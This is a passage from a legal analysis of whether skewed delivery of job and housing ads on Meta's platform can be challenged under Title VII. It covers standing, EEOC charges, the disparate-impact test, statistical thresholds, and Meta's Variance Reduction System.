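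The reasoning in *Opiotennione* would make a delivery case harder still, because skewed delivery usually leaves the disadvantaged group with some chance of seeing the ad. Suppose an audience contains 10,000 women, and even-handed delivery would show a job ad to 1,000 of them, but the platform shows it to only 600. Of the 9,400 women who miss the ad, about 9,000 would have missed it anyway. The other 400 or so, about 4% of those who miss it, do so because of the skew, and nobody outside the platform can tell which women they are.

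The audits measure delivery to groups, so they cannot identify any individual who was not shown an ad because of the skew. A plaintiff could use them to support the claim that Facebook's system skews delivery, but she would need other facts to show that it skewed delivery against her.

A plaintiff who sued the platform over ad delivery would have an advantage over Opiotennione, because she would be challenging Facebook's role in choosing recipients, which broke the link between Opiotennione and the property managers. The system also makes a separate prediction for each user. If Meta's records showed that it gave a licensed driver a low score for trucking ads because she was a woman, that would look much more like personal treatment than Opiotennione's membership in an excluded age group did. The driver would ordinarily get those records only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

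Plaintiffs might get around this problem by adapting the *Vargas* plaintiff's method. Two people with matching work histories could search a platform's job listings at the same time and compare the results. This would test search results and recommendations more readily than ads in a feed, which users don't request. Plaintiffs can also sue in state or local courts, which do not have to follow the federal rules on standing.

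### The charges before the EEOC

A person has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. The agency can investigate harm that an individual could not prove alone. Charges about Facebook were filed both before and after it restricted targeting for job ads.

In 2018 the Communications Workers of America and several workers filed dozens of charges against employers that had used targeting to hide job ads on Facebook from women or from people above a certain age. That September the union and three women also filed charges over targeting against Facebook itself.

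The charges against employers led the EEOC to issue findings against seven of them in 2019. Those findings concerned ad audiences that the employers had picked. Such a finding opens settlement talks but does not bind a court.

Facebook settled with the union and other civil rights groups in March 2019 and agreed to stop employers from targeting job ads by age, sex or race. The settlement left the delivery algorithm in place and ended the dispute before the EEOC or a court decided whether Title VII applies to Facebook.

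Real Women in Trucking's charge of December 2022 is about the delivery of more than 75 job ads, mostly open to all adults. For an ad seeking truck drivers in the Raleigh-Durham area of North Carolina, the audience was 94% men. The audience was 83% women for an ad for hospitality and food service jobs at a health care facility. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi compared these figures with the share of women among users Facebook had labeled as interested in job hunting, which was 54%.

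The charge has the opposite strengths and weaknesses from the 2021 audit. It involves real employers' campaigns and an organization of working truck drivers, some of whom were looking for jobs on Facebook. But no paired ads ran alongside the employers' ads to rule out other causes of skew, and women's share of all job seekers is a poor guide to their share of qualified truck drivers. The ads also weren't a random sample, because Facebook published viewers' sex and age only for ads it had classified as political or social. Some job ads were in that category, occasionally by mistake. The lawyers pointed out that Meta has the same figures for every job ad and could give them to the EEOC.

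The charge was still pending in December 2023, when lawyers from AARP Foundation (2023), the charitable arm of the older Americans' group AARP, joined it. The EEOC must keep charges confidential, and neither the agency nor the complainants appear to have announced an outcome since. The EEOC's September 2025 order to close disparate-impact investigations would have ended any part of this investigation that relied only on disparate impact. The complainants could still ask the agency for a right-to-sue notice and take the claim to court.

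## Disparate impact: proving a discriminatory effect

Disparate impact is the natural theory for a claim about skewed ad delivery because the plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone intended the skew. Under Title VII, the plaintiff still has to trace the unequal effect to a particular practice, which the defendant may then justify.

### The test since 1991

After *Griggs*, courts disagreed for two decades about who had to prove what. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers held most of the jobs on the canning lines at Alaskan salmon canneries, and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court required workers to identify the specific practice that caused such an imbalance. It also held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. In the Civil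 Rights Act of 1991, Congress overrode the ruling on the employer's burden but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice, as the Office of Legal Counsel explains.

The 1991 Act wrote the test into Title VII:

1. The plaintiff proves that the defendant uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
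3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the defendant refuses to adopt an alternative that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

In their 2024 audit, Imana and colleagues oversimplify this test when they argue that a significant racial disparity shifts the burden to the platform. The burden shifts only after the plaintiff proves that the defendant's practice caused the disparity. Even then, the platform has to prove only its justification, and the plaintiff has to prove an alternative. The researchers understate the value of their work here, because a paired-ad audit is a way of finding the source of a disparity.

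### Naming the practice

A plaintiff suing a platform would name its delivery algorithm as the challenged practice, while one suing an employer would name the decision to advertise through that algorithm with a given objective. In either case, the audits provide unusually good evidence of causation. In *Wards Cove*, according to the Supreme Court, the trial court had found that part of the racial imbalance arose because the company filled many cannery jobs through a union whose members were mostly nonwhite. Pairing two ads rules out many innocent explanations of this kind.

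Meta could object that "the algorithm" is not a particular practice, because delivery combines predicted action rates, quality scores, automated bids and budget limits, and an outside auditor cannot tell which of these produced the gap. Under the 1991 Act, however, a court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. Meta might reply that its engineers can separate the parts by switching one off and rerunning the auction, but the plaintiff could then demand the results.

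### Is seeing an ad an employment opportunity?

Title VII forbids employers from classifying applicants in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive" anyone of employment opportunities. Plaintiffs would emphasize "tend to", because a woman who does not hear about an opening is less likely to apply.

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) gives some support to plaintiffs who challenge skewed ad delivery. A state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam, which about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The agency then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed that Black candidates had a higher promotion rate overall. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defense, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete. By the same reasoning, an employer could not defend a skewed ad by showing that it hired many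 women through other channels.

But the exam in *Teal* ruled out everyone who failed it, while a woman who isn't shown an ad can still find the job another way. The main federal guidance on hiring tests, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), excludes recruitment practices. The *Guidelines* do cover "referral", which might include ad delivery if a court treated the platform as an employment agency. In guidance on algorithms that it later withdrew, the EEOC wrote that Title VII applies to recruitment, but it discussed disparate impact only for selection procedures, such as those used in hiring and promotion. No court appears to have decided whether being shown a job ad is itself an employment opportunity.

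Plaintiffs who call the platform an employment agency face another problem, because the section on employment agencies has no "tend to deprive" clause. It prohibits agencies from refusing to refer people "because of" sex or race, or classifying them "on the basis of" either, and a platform could argue that these words require intent. Plaintiffs can answer that the 1991 test applies to any "respondent", which the statute defines to include employment agencies.

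Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, whose clause on classification mentions an employer's "employees" but not applicants. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit rejected such a claim by a 49-year-old man who had applied for a sales job. The company's hiring guidelines told recruiters to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. The Seventh Circuit agreed in *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), in which a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a post that capped experience at seven years. Dissenting judges in *Kleber* pointed out that the clause protects "any individual" from losing employment opportunities, which would naturally include someone looking for work.

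Neither ruling binds the federal courts in California, where Judge Lin has let Mobley's age claim against Workday proceed. But a 58-year-old who never saw an ad is harder to classify as an applicant than Villarreal or Kleber, who both applied.

### Choosing the people to compare

In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court rejected the comparison between the company's two groups of workers because people on the canning line were not necessarily qualified for the other jobs. The proper comparison was with qualified people in the relevant labor market. For an ad, the nearest equivalent is the targeted users who were qualified and online, the baseline that Imana and colleagues adopted in 2021. However, an outside auditor cannot count those users.

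Pairing the ads avoids the need to count qualified users, because both ads draw on the same group. But it does not show how likely a qualified woman was to see either ad. A court would normally want that figure, called a selection rate, for men and women separately and for the right labor market. A random sample of North Carolina voters, for example, would not represent the people an Oklahoma trucking company recruits from.

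### Statistical significance and the four-fifths guideline

In *Hazelwood*, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance an unlikely explanation, and many of the Facebook results far exceed that. But in a large enough sample, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. If women made up 50% of one ad's audience and 51% of another's, the gap would become significant once each ad had about 19,200 viewers. Meta's complete records cover far larger campaigns, so almost any gap in them would be significant.

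Federal agencies use a separate rule of thumb, the four-fifths guideline, under which they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a test, the women's pass rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

The college audit's figures can illustrate the calculation, although the guideline does not cover education or recruitment. Each target audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. If equal numbers of each group were available to see the ad, dividing the Black share of the people shown the ad by the white share gives the ratio of the two selection rates.

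In one run with neutral ads, Colorado State's ad reached an audience that was 46.61% Black and 53.13% white, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.88. In one run with the colleges' own ads, Fort Hays State's ad reached an audience that was 42.35% Black and 57.09% white, a ratio of 0.74. Both ads came from pairs with a statistically significant gap, but only the Fort Hays ad's ratio would fall below the four-fifths threshold.

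The assumption about availability is weak because Meta does not tell advertisers how many people on the uploaded list have accounts or used them that day. Suppose 2,000 people saw Colorado State's ad, 932 of them Black and 1,063 white. The ratio depends heavily on how many people were online.

| Available to see the ad | Black users' rate | White users' rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 Black, 15,000 white | 6.2% | 7.1% | 0.88 |
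| 5,000 Black, 5,700 white | 18.6% | 18.6% | 1.00 |
| 5,700 Black, 5,000 white | 16.4% | 21.3% | 0.77 |

The same audience could therefore reflect no disparity or one large enough to fail the guideline. Similarly, the Fort Hays ratio would rise from 0.74 to 0.80 if about 8% more white users than Black users were online.

Comparing both ads in a pair removes the unknown but gives a less specific answer. In the same run, American InterContinental's ad reached an audience that was 54.56% Black, or about 1.20 Black viewers for every white viewer. Fort Hays's ad reached 0.74 Black viewers for every white viewer. Dividing 0.74 by 1.20 gives 0.62, which does not depend on how many people of each race were online, because both ads drew on the same people.

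If Fort Hays's ad had reached Black and white users at equal rates, white users' rate for American InterContinental's ad would have been only 62% of Black users' rate. If the two ads shared the skew equally, each would have a ratio of about 0.79, the square root of 0.62. Any other split would put one ad below 0.79. On these figures, at least one of the two ads therefore fell below four-fifths, though the figures don't show which one. But 0.79 is only just below the threshold, and with 1,500 viewers per ad, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.84. For the run with Colorado State and Strayer, the same calculation gives 0.86, so both of those ads could have passed.

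The guideline is not a strict cutoff even for hiring tests. Agencies may act on a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. They may ignore a larger difference if it is based on small numbers. Courts can use measures other than ratios, which can make a small difference look large. In the first row of the table, the two rates differ by less than one percentage point, and the ad would have had to reach 131 more Black users to match the number of white viewers. The gap would matter more if Meta's system repeated it across thousands of campaigns.

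### From test ads to real applicants

A plaintiff has to prove that a practice harmed real job seekers. Imana and colleagues advertised real jobs, but they were not the employers, and their ads ran for a day at most. An audit like theirs can show how Facebook's system behaves, but the plaintiff would still need evidence that it behaved that way in an employer's own campaign.

The Real Women in Trucking charge contains that kind of evidence but has no paired ads. The charge and the audits make a better case together than either does alone, although the audits tested ads for different jobs.

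An employer can also argue that a skewed ad barely changes its overall applicant pool, because the ad is only one source of applicants. Suppose a company attracts 100 applicants, ten of them through Facebook, and would have had equal numbers of men and women if delivery had been even. If eight of the ten Facebook applicants are men instead of five, men's share of all applicants rises only from 50% to 53%. *Teal* suggests that a court should still examine the Facebook step separately. Under the agencies' more lenient guidelines, the government usually leaves individual steps alone if the whole selection process has no adverse impact.

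Meta may have much of the missing evidence. It knows which eligible users were online and what score each one received. When an employer asks for conversions, Meta also receives data on who applied, which its system needs to find similar people. Those records could show whether women who were not shown an ad were as likely to apply as men who were. They would be less useful for determining who was qualified, since Meta has no particular reason to collect data on whether an applicant can drive a truck.

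### Engagement as a business necessity

Meta would probably argue in defense of its system that engagement predicts interest, so optimizing for it finds willing applicants and saves employers money. This argument fits poorly with the statutory words "job related for the position in question." Those words suit an exam or a strength test, which is supposed to measure whether someone can do the work, but a predicted click does not measure whether a woman can deliver pizza. An employer could still argue that it needs to recruit at a reasonable cost, but that need relates more to its recruiting budget than to the delivery job.

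The strength of the defense depends on how strictly a court reads "business necessity", which Title VII does not define. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court required a "manifest relationship" between the practice and the job. In *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, the law professor Andrew Spiropoulos describes early cases that placed a heavy burden on employers and later ones that eased it. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), for example, four Supreme Court justices wrote that employers do not need formal studies proving that a test predicts job performance.

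The Office of Legal Counsel goes much further, arguing that a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose and that courts should presume employment practices are job-related. Engagement optimization would pass that test almost automatically. This reading is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "necessity", and the Office defends it mainly as a way to avoid a conflict with the Constitution.

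Under a stricter reading, Meta or the employer would have to prove that the predictions deliver what the employer needs. Showing an ad to the people most likely to click may not produce the most applications. Suppose it costs $10 to show an ad to 1,000 people. Of 1,000 men, 12 click and three apply. Of 1,000 women, ten click and four apply. A click costs 83 cents from men and $1 from women, so a system that maximizes clicks would favor men. But an application costs $3.33 from men and $2.50 from women, so the skew would raise the employer's cost per applicant.

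The defense is stronger when the system optimizes for applications, as it could in the main round of the Facebook job audit, and would be stronger still if the system predicted which applicants were qualified. It is weakest for the reach objective, because an advertiser who chooses it is not asking for likely applicants.

In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025), David Brody, a lawyer who formerly led the team that developed the Equal Rights Center's case, rejects the defense on principle. He draws on two railroad cases, *Mitchell v. United States* (1941) and *Henderson v. United States* (1950). Railroads had argued that few Black passengers wanted certain services, such as first-class seats or meals in the dining car. The Supreme Court answered that low average demand did not justify denying equal service to an individual passenger who wanted it. On this view,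 the fact that most women do not want to drive trucks does not justify denying equal service to a woman who does.

That is a good moral objection to sorting people by group averages, but the railroad cases are an imperfect precedent. The railroads openly separated passengers by race, and the statute governed common carriers. Title VII's disparate-impact provisions apply to neutral practices and expressly let a defendant justify an unequal effect. If Meta's system turned out to use sex or race itself, the railroad cases would be a closer precedent, but the plaintiff would then have a disparate-treatment claim.

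Brody also reports Meta's argument that any discrepancies even out at scale. Even if women and men saw the same number of job ads overall, that would not answer a complaint about a particular job. Extra ads for hospital food service do not make up for the truck-driving ads a woman misses, and *Teal* suggests that a balanced overall result does not excuse a discriminatory step.

### Proving an alternative

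If the defendant proves business necessity, the plaintiff needs to show a practical way to deliver ads with less skew. The 2021 audit suggests two possibilities. Facebook's gaps were narrower when the researchers chose to optimize for reach, and LinkedIn delivered most of the same ad pairs with no significant gap. Neither finding shows that the alternative would serve employers equally well. Ads that maximize reach may bring in fewer applicants for the money, and LinkedIn has different users and different data about them. The most obvious candidate is Meta's Variance Reduction System, because Meta already applies it to job ads and could adjust its strength.

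Courts may also disagree about how good the alternative has to be. The Office of Legal Counsel says the alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and that a plaintiff loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Suppose a change to the algorithm halved the gap between men and women but raised the cost of an application from $3.00 to $3.10. The plaintiff would lose under the Office's reading but might win before a court that allowed a small extra cost.

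The Office takes this standard partly from *Wards Cove*, which is open to challenge because the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. But the four justices in *Watson* had already written in 1988 that cost was relevant. A court could therefore consider cost without rejecting an alternative just because it is slightly more expensive.

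The plaintiff must also show that the defendant "refuses" the alternative. An employer arguably has not refused an alternative it has never heard of. A worker or civil rights group could more easily prove refusal if it sent the employer or platform an audit and a specific proposal before suing.

### What federal agencies enforce and what private plaintiffs can claim

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that relied on the theory. In September the EEOC ordered its disparate-impact investigations closed. The Justice Department tied its June 2026 opinion on Title VII to the same executive order, according to Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026).

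In that opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal effects pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outscored the others. The Office would therefore use disparate impact only to detect practices that probably involve hidden discriminatory intent.

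*Griggs* is difficult to reconcile with this position, because the employer lost without any finding of discriminatory intent, and Congress later wrote disparate-impact liability into the statute. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in *Griggs*. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

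The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. If the Court extended that approach to Title VII, private plaintiffs would face the same limit. But the constitutional argument is mainly about race, and the audits of job ad delivery measured differences by sex. Courts review government classifications by sex less strictly than those by race, so the argument may be weaker against a claim that Facebook showed a job ad to fewer women. The Office expressly leaves age claims aside because the Constitution gives age no special protection.

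The opinion would probably defeat most claims based on engagement optimization, because it makes business necessity easy for defendants to show and less discriminatory alternatives hard for plaintiffs to prove. It also demands strong proof of causation, but that would be less of an obstacle, since the audits are strongest on that point.

The agencies have also begun to withdraw older guidance. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on July 6, 2026, according to Ogletree, an employment law firm. On July 31, the office that manages the federal workforce removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules, according to NT Lakis, another law firm. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

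The EEOC's plan to rescind its version of the Uniform Guidelines includes the four-fifths guideline. The White House was reviewing the plan in October. According to National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the change would not affect how other agencies apply their versions. The EEOC (2026) has separately proposed to stop requiring employers to report the makeup of their workforces. Auditors would then lose a standard source of the race and sex figures they need to find employers with contrasting workforces.

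None of this changes the claims a private plaintiff can bring under Title VII. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC's guidelines never had the force of a statute, though courts have often consulted them, and judges can keep using the four-fifths ratio after the agency abandons it.

If the EEOC declines to investigate a worker's charge, she has 90 days to sue after the agency issues a right-to-sue notice. But she loses the help of an agency that can subpoena a company's records before any lawsuit begins. She would have to base her complaint on public evidence, such as the audits and the platform's ad reports, and persuade a judge to let the case proceed before she could demand Meta's data on who was online and eligible.

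## Whether less skewed delivery is possible: Meta's Variance Reduction System

Even if a platform proves that its delivery algorithm is a business necessity, a plaintiff can win a disparate-impact case by showing that the platform refuses a workable alternative. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), launched in January 2023, may be such an alternative. It brings the audience of a housing ad closer to the demographic mix of the users the advertiser targeted. Meta also applies the system to job ads, though apparently in a weaker form.

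### The housing case

The VRS resulted from a federal case under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development began investigating Facebook's housing ads in 2018 and charged the company with discrimination on March 28, 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, which passed the case to the Justice Department, and the department and the company negotiated for three years.

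The Justice Department described its own tests in its June 2022 complaint. It used real ads for single-family homes in two neighboring towns in southern New York State, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% white. The department placed over 150 ads, aimed at equal numbers of Black and white users who lived near the towns and were similar in age, sex and income. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times. It showed homes in the mostly white town disproportionately to white users and homes in the mostly Black town disproportionately to Black users.

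Home prices differed between the towns, so matching the users by income ruled out income as an innocent explanation. The department said further tests also ruled out users' expressed interest in living in one of the towns. The audits of job and college ads leave open the objection that users' interests explain the skew. The department's tests would answer it, but the department did not explain how it ran them and published no percentages.

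No court weighed this evidence, because the two sides filed a settlement on the same day as the complaint. Meta denied wrongdoing and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to its conduct, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022). Under the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum and about what it earned from ads every 32 seconds in 2021. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the users eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it.

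The settlement covered only housing, but Meta announced it would extend the system to employment and credit ads, IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* reported. Romer-Friedman, the lawyer who later helped bring the truckers' charge against Meta, told ProPublica that "it's never been a question of feasibility to eliminate algorithmic bias". The settlement supports a more modest version of that claim, because it required Meta to reduce skew rather than eliminate it.

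### How the system works

The VRS starts when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, employment or credit. It then works in four steps, which Imana and colleagues reconstructed from the settlement and Meta's technical papers for their 2025 evaluation.

1. **Setting a baseline.** Meta takes the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad in the past 30 days. It weights each user by the number of ads they saw in that time. If an ad targets 1,000 men who each saw 40 ads and 1,000 women who each saw 60, the baseline is 60% women.
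2. **Estimating group shares.** Meta takes sex from users' profiles. It estimates race from surname and zip code, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.
3. **Measuring the variance.** Meta compares each group's share of the ad's views with its share of the baseline, adds up the differences and halves the total. If the baseline is 55% women and 45% men, and women account for 40% of an ad's views, the variance is ½(15 + 15), or 15%. In other words, 15 of every 100 views would have to move from men to women to match the baseline.
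4. **Adjusting bids.** A machine-learning model raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for each user to shrink the variance, and Meta repeats the measurement as the ad runs.

In the invented auction between a trucking company and a shoe retailer, the trucking ad was worth 10 cents for Mark and 4 cents for Anna, and the shoe ad was worth 6 cents for each of them. Suppose too few women have seen the trucking ad. The VRS could multiply the bid for Anna by 1.6, which would raise the trucking ad's value to 6.4 cents, so she would see it instead of the shoe ad. It could also multiply the bid for Mark by 0.5, which would lower the value to 5 cents, so he would see the shoe ad.

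The model that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of Anna as a user and the latest variance, but not her sex. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid for someone like her would narrow the gap. The advertiser cannot see these adjustments or what they cost.

Meta's race estimates are a weak point because they use the same 50% cutoff that mislabeled many North Carolina voters in the researchers' test. An ad could therefore meet a limit when measured by estimated race but exceed it when measured by actual race.

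### Targets and the end of court oversight

The settlement required Meta to keep only a certain percentage of housing ads within each limit. The two sides agreed on these targets in January 2023 and set them out in a letter to the judge (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, 2023). The table gives the first and last targets for ads with more than 1,000 views.

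| Limit on variance | Ads within limit by April 2023 | Ads within limit by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% |

A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance every four months. Meta paid the firm and supplied the data, and Guidehouse ran no test ads. It recalculated the variances from Meta's totals, so it could catch errors in Meta's arithmetic more easily than errors in the totals themselves.

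The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, along with the court's power to enforce it. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said what would happen to the VRS afterward. Without an extension, Meta has been free since that date to weaken the VRS for housing ads or switch it off, as it always was for job ads. The government's promise not to sue Meta over such conduct lasted only as long as the settlement, so it could bring a new case about later ads. But given its retreat from disparate impact, the government is unlikely to bring a case based on unequal effects alone.

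For a private plaintiff, whether the system is still running matters less than the fact that Meta has shown it can build and operate one. In January 2023, the federal government concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

### Testing the system from outside

To isolate the effect of the VRS, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once labeled as housing and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers used six other ads, including ones for a hair product, golf, insurance and two universities. Each ad had a $20 budget, ran for 24 hours and targeted 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers measured either race or sex and repeated every test on three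 audiences, which gave 36 pairs.

The system reduced racial skew. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without it, but below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15. Skew by sex was smaller, with variance already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS. This is partly circular, since ads tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 55% women, is nearly the same as the makeup of the accounts Meta matched to the uploaded voters (43% Black and 55% women), so the circularity is unlikely to explain the result.

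With the VRS on, an ad reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The versions with and without the VRS ran to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Different rival bids may therefore have affected any single pair, but such random differences should largely cancel out over 36 pairs.

The job label worked much less well. The researchers ran the hair ad under each label to three audiences.

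| Label on the hair ad | Black share of audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Relative to the estimated baseline of 42%, the housing label removed nearly all of the skew, while the employment and credit labels removed perhaps a quarter. Meta has published no targets for employment and credit ads, and it may tolerate more variance there. The result comes from a single ad, so a plaintiff would want to repeat the test with real job ads. If the result held up, the plaintiff could propose as an alternative that Meta treat job ads as it has treated housing ads, and Meta could hardly argue that this was technically impossible.

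Meta could still argue that the Variance Reduction System costs too much. A 12% cost increase would probably rule it out as an alternative under the Office of Legal Counsel's strict reading of Title VII, though a more lenient court might accept it. The figure also depends on Meta's choice to pass the cost to advertisers. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could change how it prices these ads and bear part of the cost itself.

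### What the settlement allowed

An ad can meet the settlement's targets without giving more people a chance to see it, because the targets are based on the number of views rather than the number of people reached. Suppose a housing ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Half of the views are by women, so if the baseline is also half women, the variance is zero even though only one woman saw the ad.

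Meta can also narrow a gap by showing the ad to fewer people in the favored group without showing it to more people in the other, which researchers call leveling down. The 2025 evaluation found signs of this with the hair ad. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad with the VRS on. In a fifth, the ad lost many viewers in one group without gaining as many in the other. The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men and reported that their conclusions still held.

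The targets also give every ad above the minimum size equal weight, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. Meta could therefore meet them while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected. The final target for race let 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. To estimate what share of views those ads could account for, Imana and colleagues used public data on about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion total views. The largest 19% of the political ads accounted for 78.9% of the views. The researchers present equal weighting as a loophole but do not report that Meta used it. Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of ads that met the limit with those that did not.

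These gaps matter in an employment case because a job seeker is harmed when she never sees the ad, and showing it ten more times to another woman does not help her. A plaintiff would do better to propose a revised VRS that counts the people who see an ad and does not let its total reach fall.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS, again in 36 comparisons. In the vast majority, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

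The experiment shows that reducing skew need not cost as much as it does with the VRS. It does not show whether splitting the budget costs more than uncorrected delivery, the practice a plaintiff would be challenging, because the researchers compared it only with the VRS. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal audiences, since some groups cost more to reach.

An employer could not use this method on Meta because Meta does not let advertisers target job ads by sex or race. Meta would have to split the budget itself, using its own estimates of race. The researchers knew the race of the voters they targeted, so Meta's version would probably be less accurate.

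### When the platform does not know who someone is

Any method that divides users into groups must account for users the platform cannot classify. Meta leaves users of unknown gender out of its variance calculation. Google has many logged-out users, so it may have too many users of unknown gender to leave them out.

Corpus and Koenecke worked on this problem with a state agency that advertised its support for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted its audience to be half men and half women, like the state's population. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and lets advertisers target only the first two groups. Splitting the budget between those two would have excluded everyone labeled unknown. The researchers note that these users are more likely to be non-binary or to use the internet little, which is associated with low income.

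They therefore designed a split that kept unknown users in the campaign and ran it in January and February 2025. The split reduced the skew toward men that they had measured in the agency's 2024 ads. It cost less than more detailed demographic targeting but controlled the audience less tightly. The campaign was for a public service, and large platforms do not let employers use such targeting for job ads. In a lawsuit, the campaign would mainly be evidence that a real advertiser can reduce skew with imperfect data at a manageable cost.

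### Whether correcting skew is itself discrimination

If the VRS lowers the bid for Mark because too many men have already seen the trucking job ad, he may miss an ad he would otherwise have seen. He could call that disparate treatment. Title VII protects men as well as women, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard. In *Ricci*, the case about the New Haven firefighters' exam, the Court held that an employer may not make a race-based decision to avoid disparate-impact liability unless it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

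Meta's most obvious reply, that the model adjusting the bids isn't given Mark's sex, is weak. The model works only because its summary of Mark carries information associated with his sex, and Meta trained it to change the mix of men and women who see an ad. Plaintiffs who argue that relying on such proxies is discrimination when an algorithm creates skew can hardly deny that it is also discrimination when an algorithm removes skew.

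A better reply is that the VRS undoes a distortion without preferring anyone. It moves the audience back toward the people the advertiser chose, using a baseline drawn from their use of the platform. This reply is persuasive if the original skew came from stereotypes or the effects of past discrimination. But if men were more interested in the job, the VRS would be taking the ad away from some interested men to show it to less interested women. The legal argument over correction therefore depends partly on what caused the skew, which is also unresolved in the legal argument over the skew itself.

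The law also treats outreach more leniently than selection. In *Ricci*, the Court said it did not question employers' efforts to give all groups a fair opportunity to apply for promotions. Housing law provides a closer comparison. In *South-Suburban Housing Center v. Board of Realtors* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed a nonprofit near Chicago to make special efforts to tell white buyers about homes in a mostly Black area, because Black buyers could still learn about and buy them. But in *United States v. Starrett City Associates* (1988), another appeals court struck down racial quotas for apartments, even though the landlord wanted to keep the complex integrated.

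Delivering an ad is closer to outreach than to assigning apartments. But the nonprofit near Chicago added white buyers without turning anyone away, while the VRS can raise or lower bids. The leveling down in the 2025 evaluation is therefore a legal weakness as well as a practical one. Meta could more easily defend a system that only added viewers from the underrepresented group.

The 2022 settlement does not resolve whether a platform may correct ad delivery in this way, and no reported decision appears to address it. Meta and the government told the judge that nobody disputed the settlement's "basic legality", but in the Justice Department's memorandum that phrase meant only that the court had the power to approve the settlement and the government the power to enforce it. In the complaint, the government had listed Meta's failure to correct its algorithms' output as one form of intentional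 discrimination. On that theory, a platform could face disparate-treatment claims both for leaving the skew alone and for correcting it.

Budget splitting would be the hardest method to defend. It reached more people for less money than the VRS did, but it would require Meta to label individual users by race or sex and set aside money for each group. The VRS uses those labels only in aggregate, so Meta can at least argue that it treats no individual differently because of race or sex.

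## Disparate treatment: proving intent when an algorithm chooses the audience

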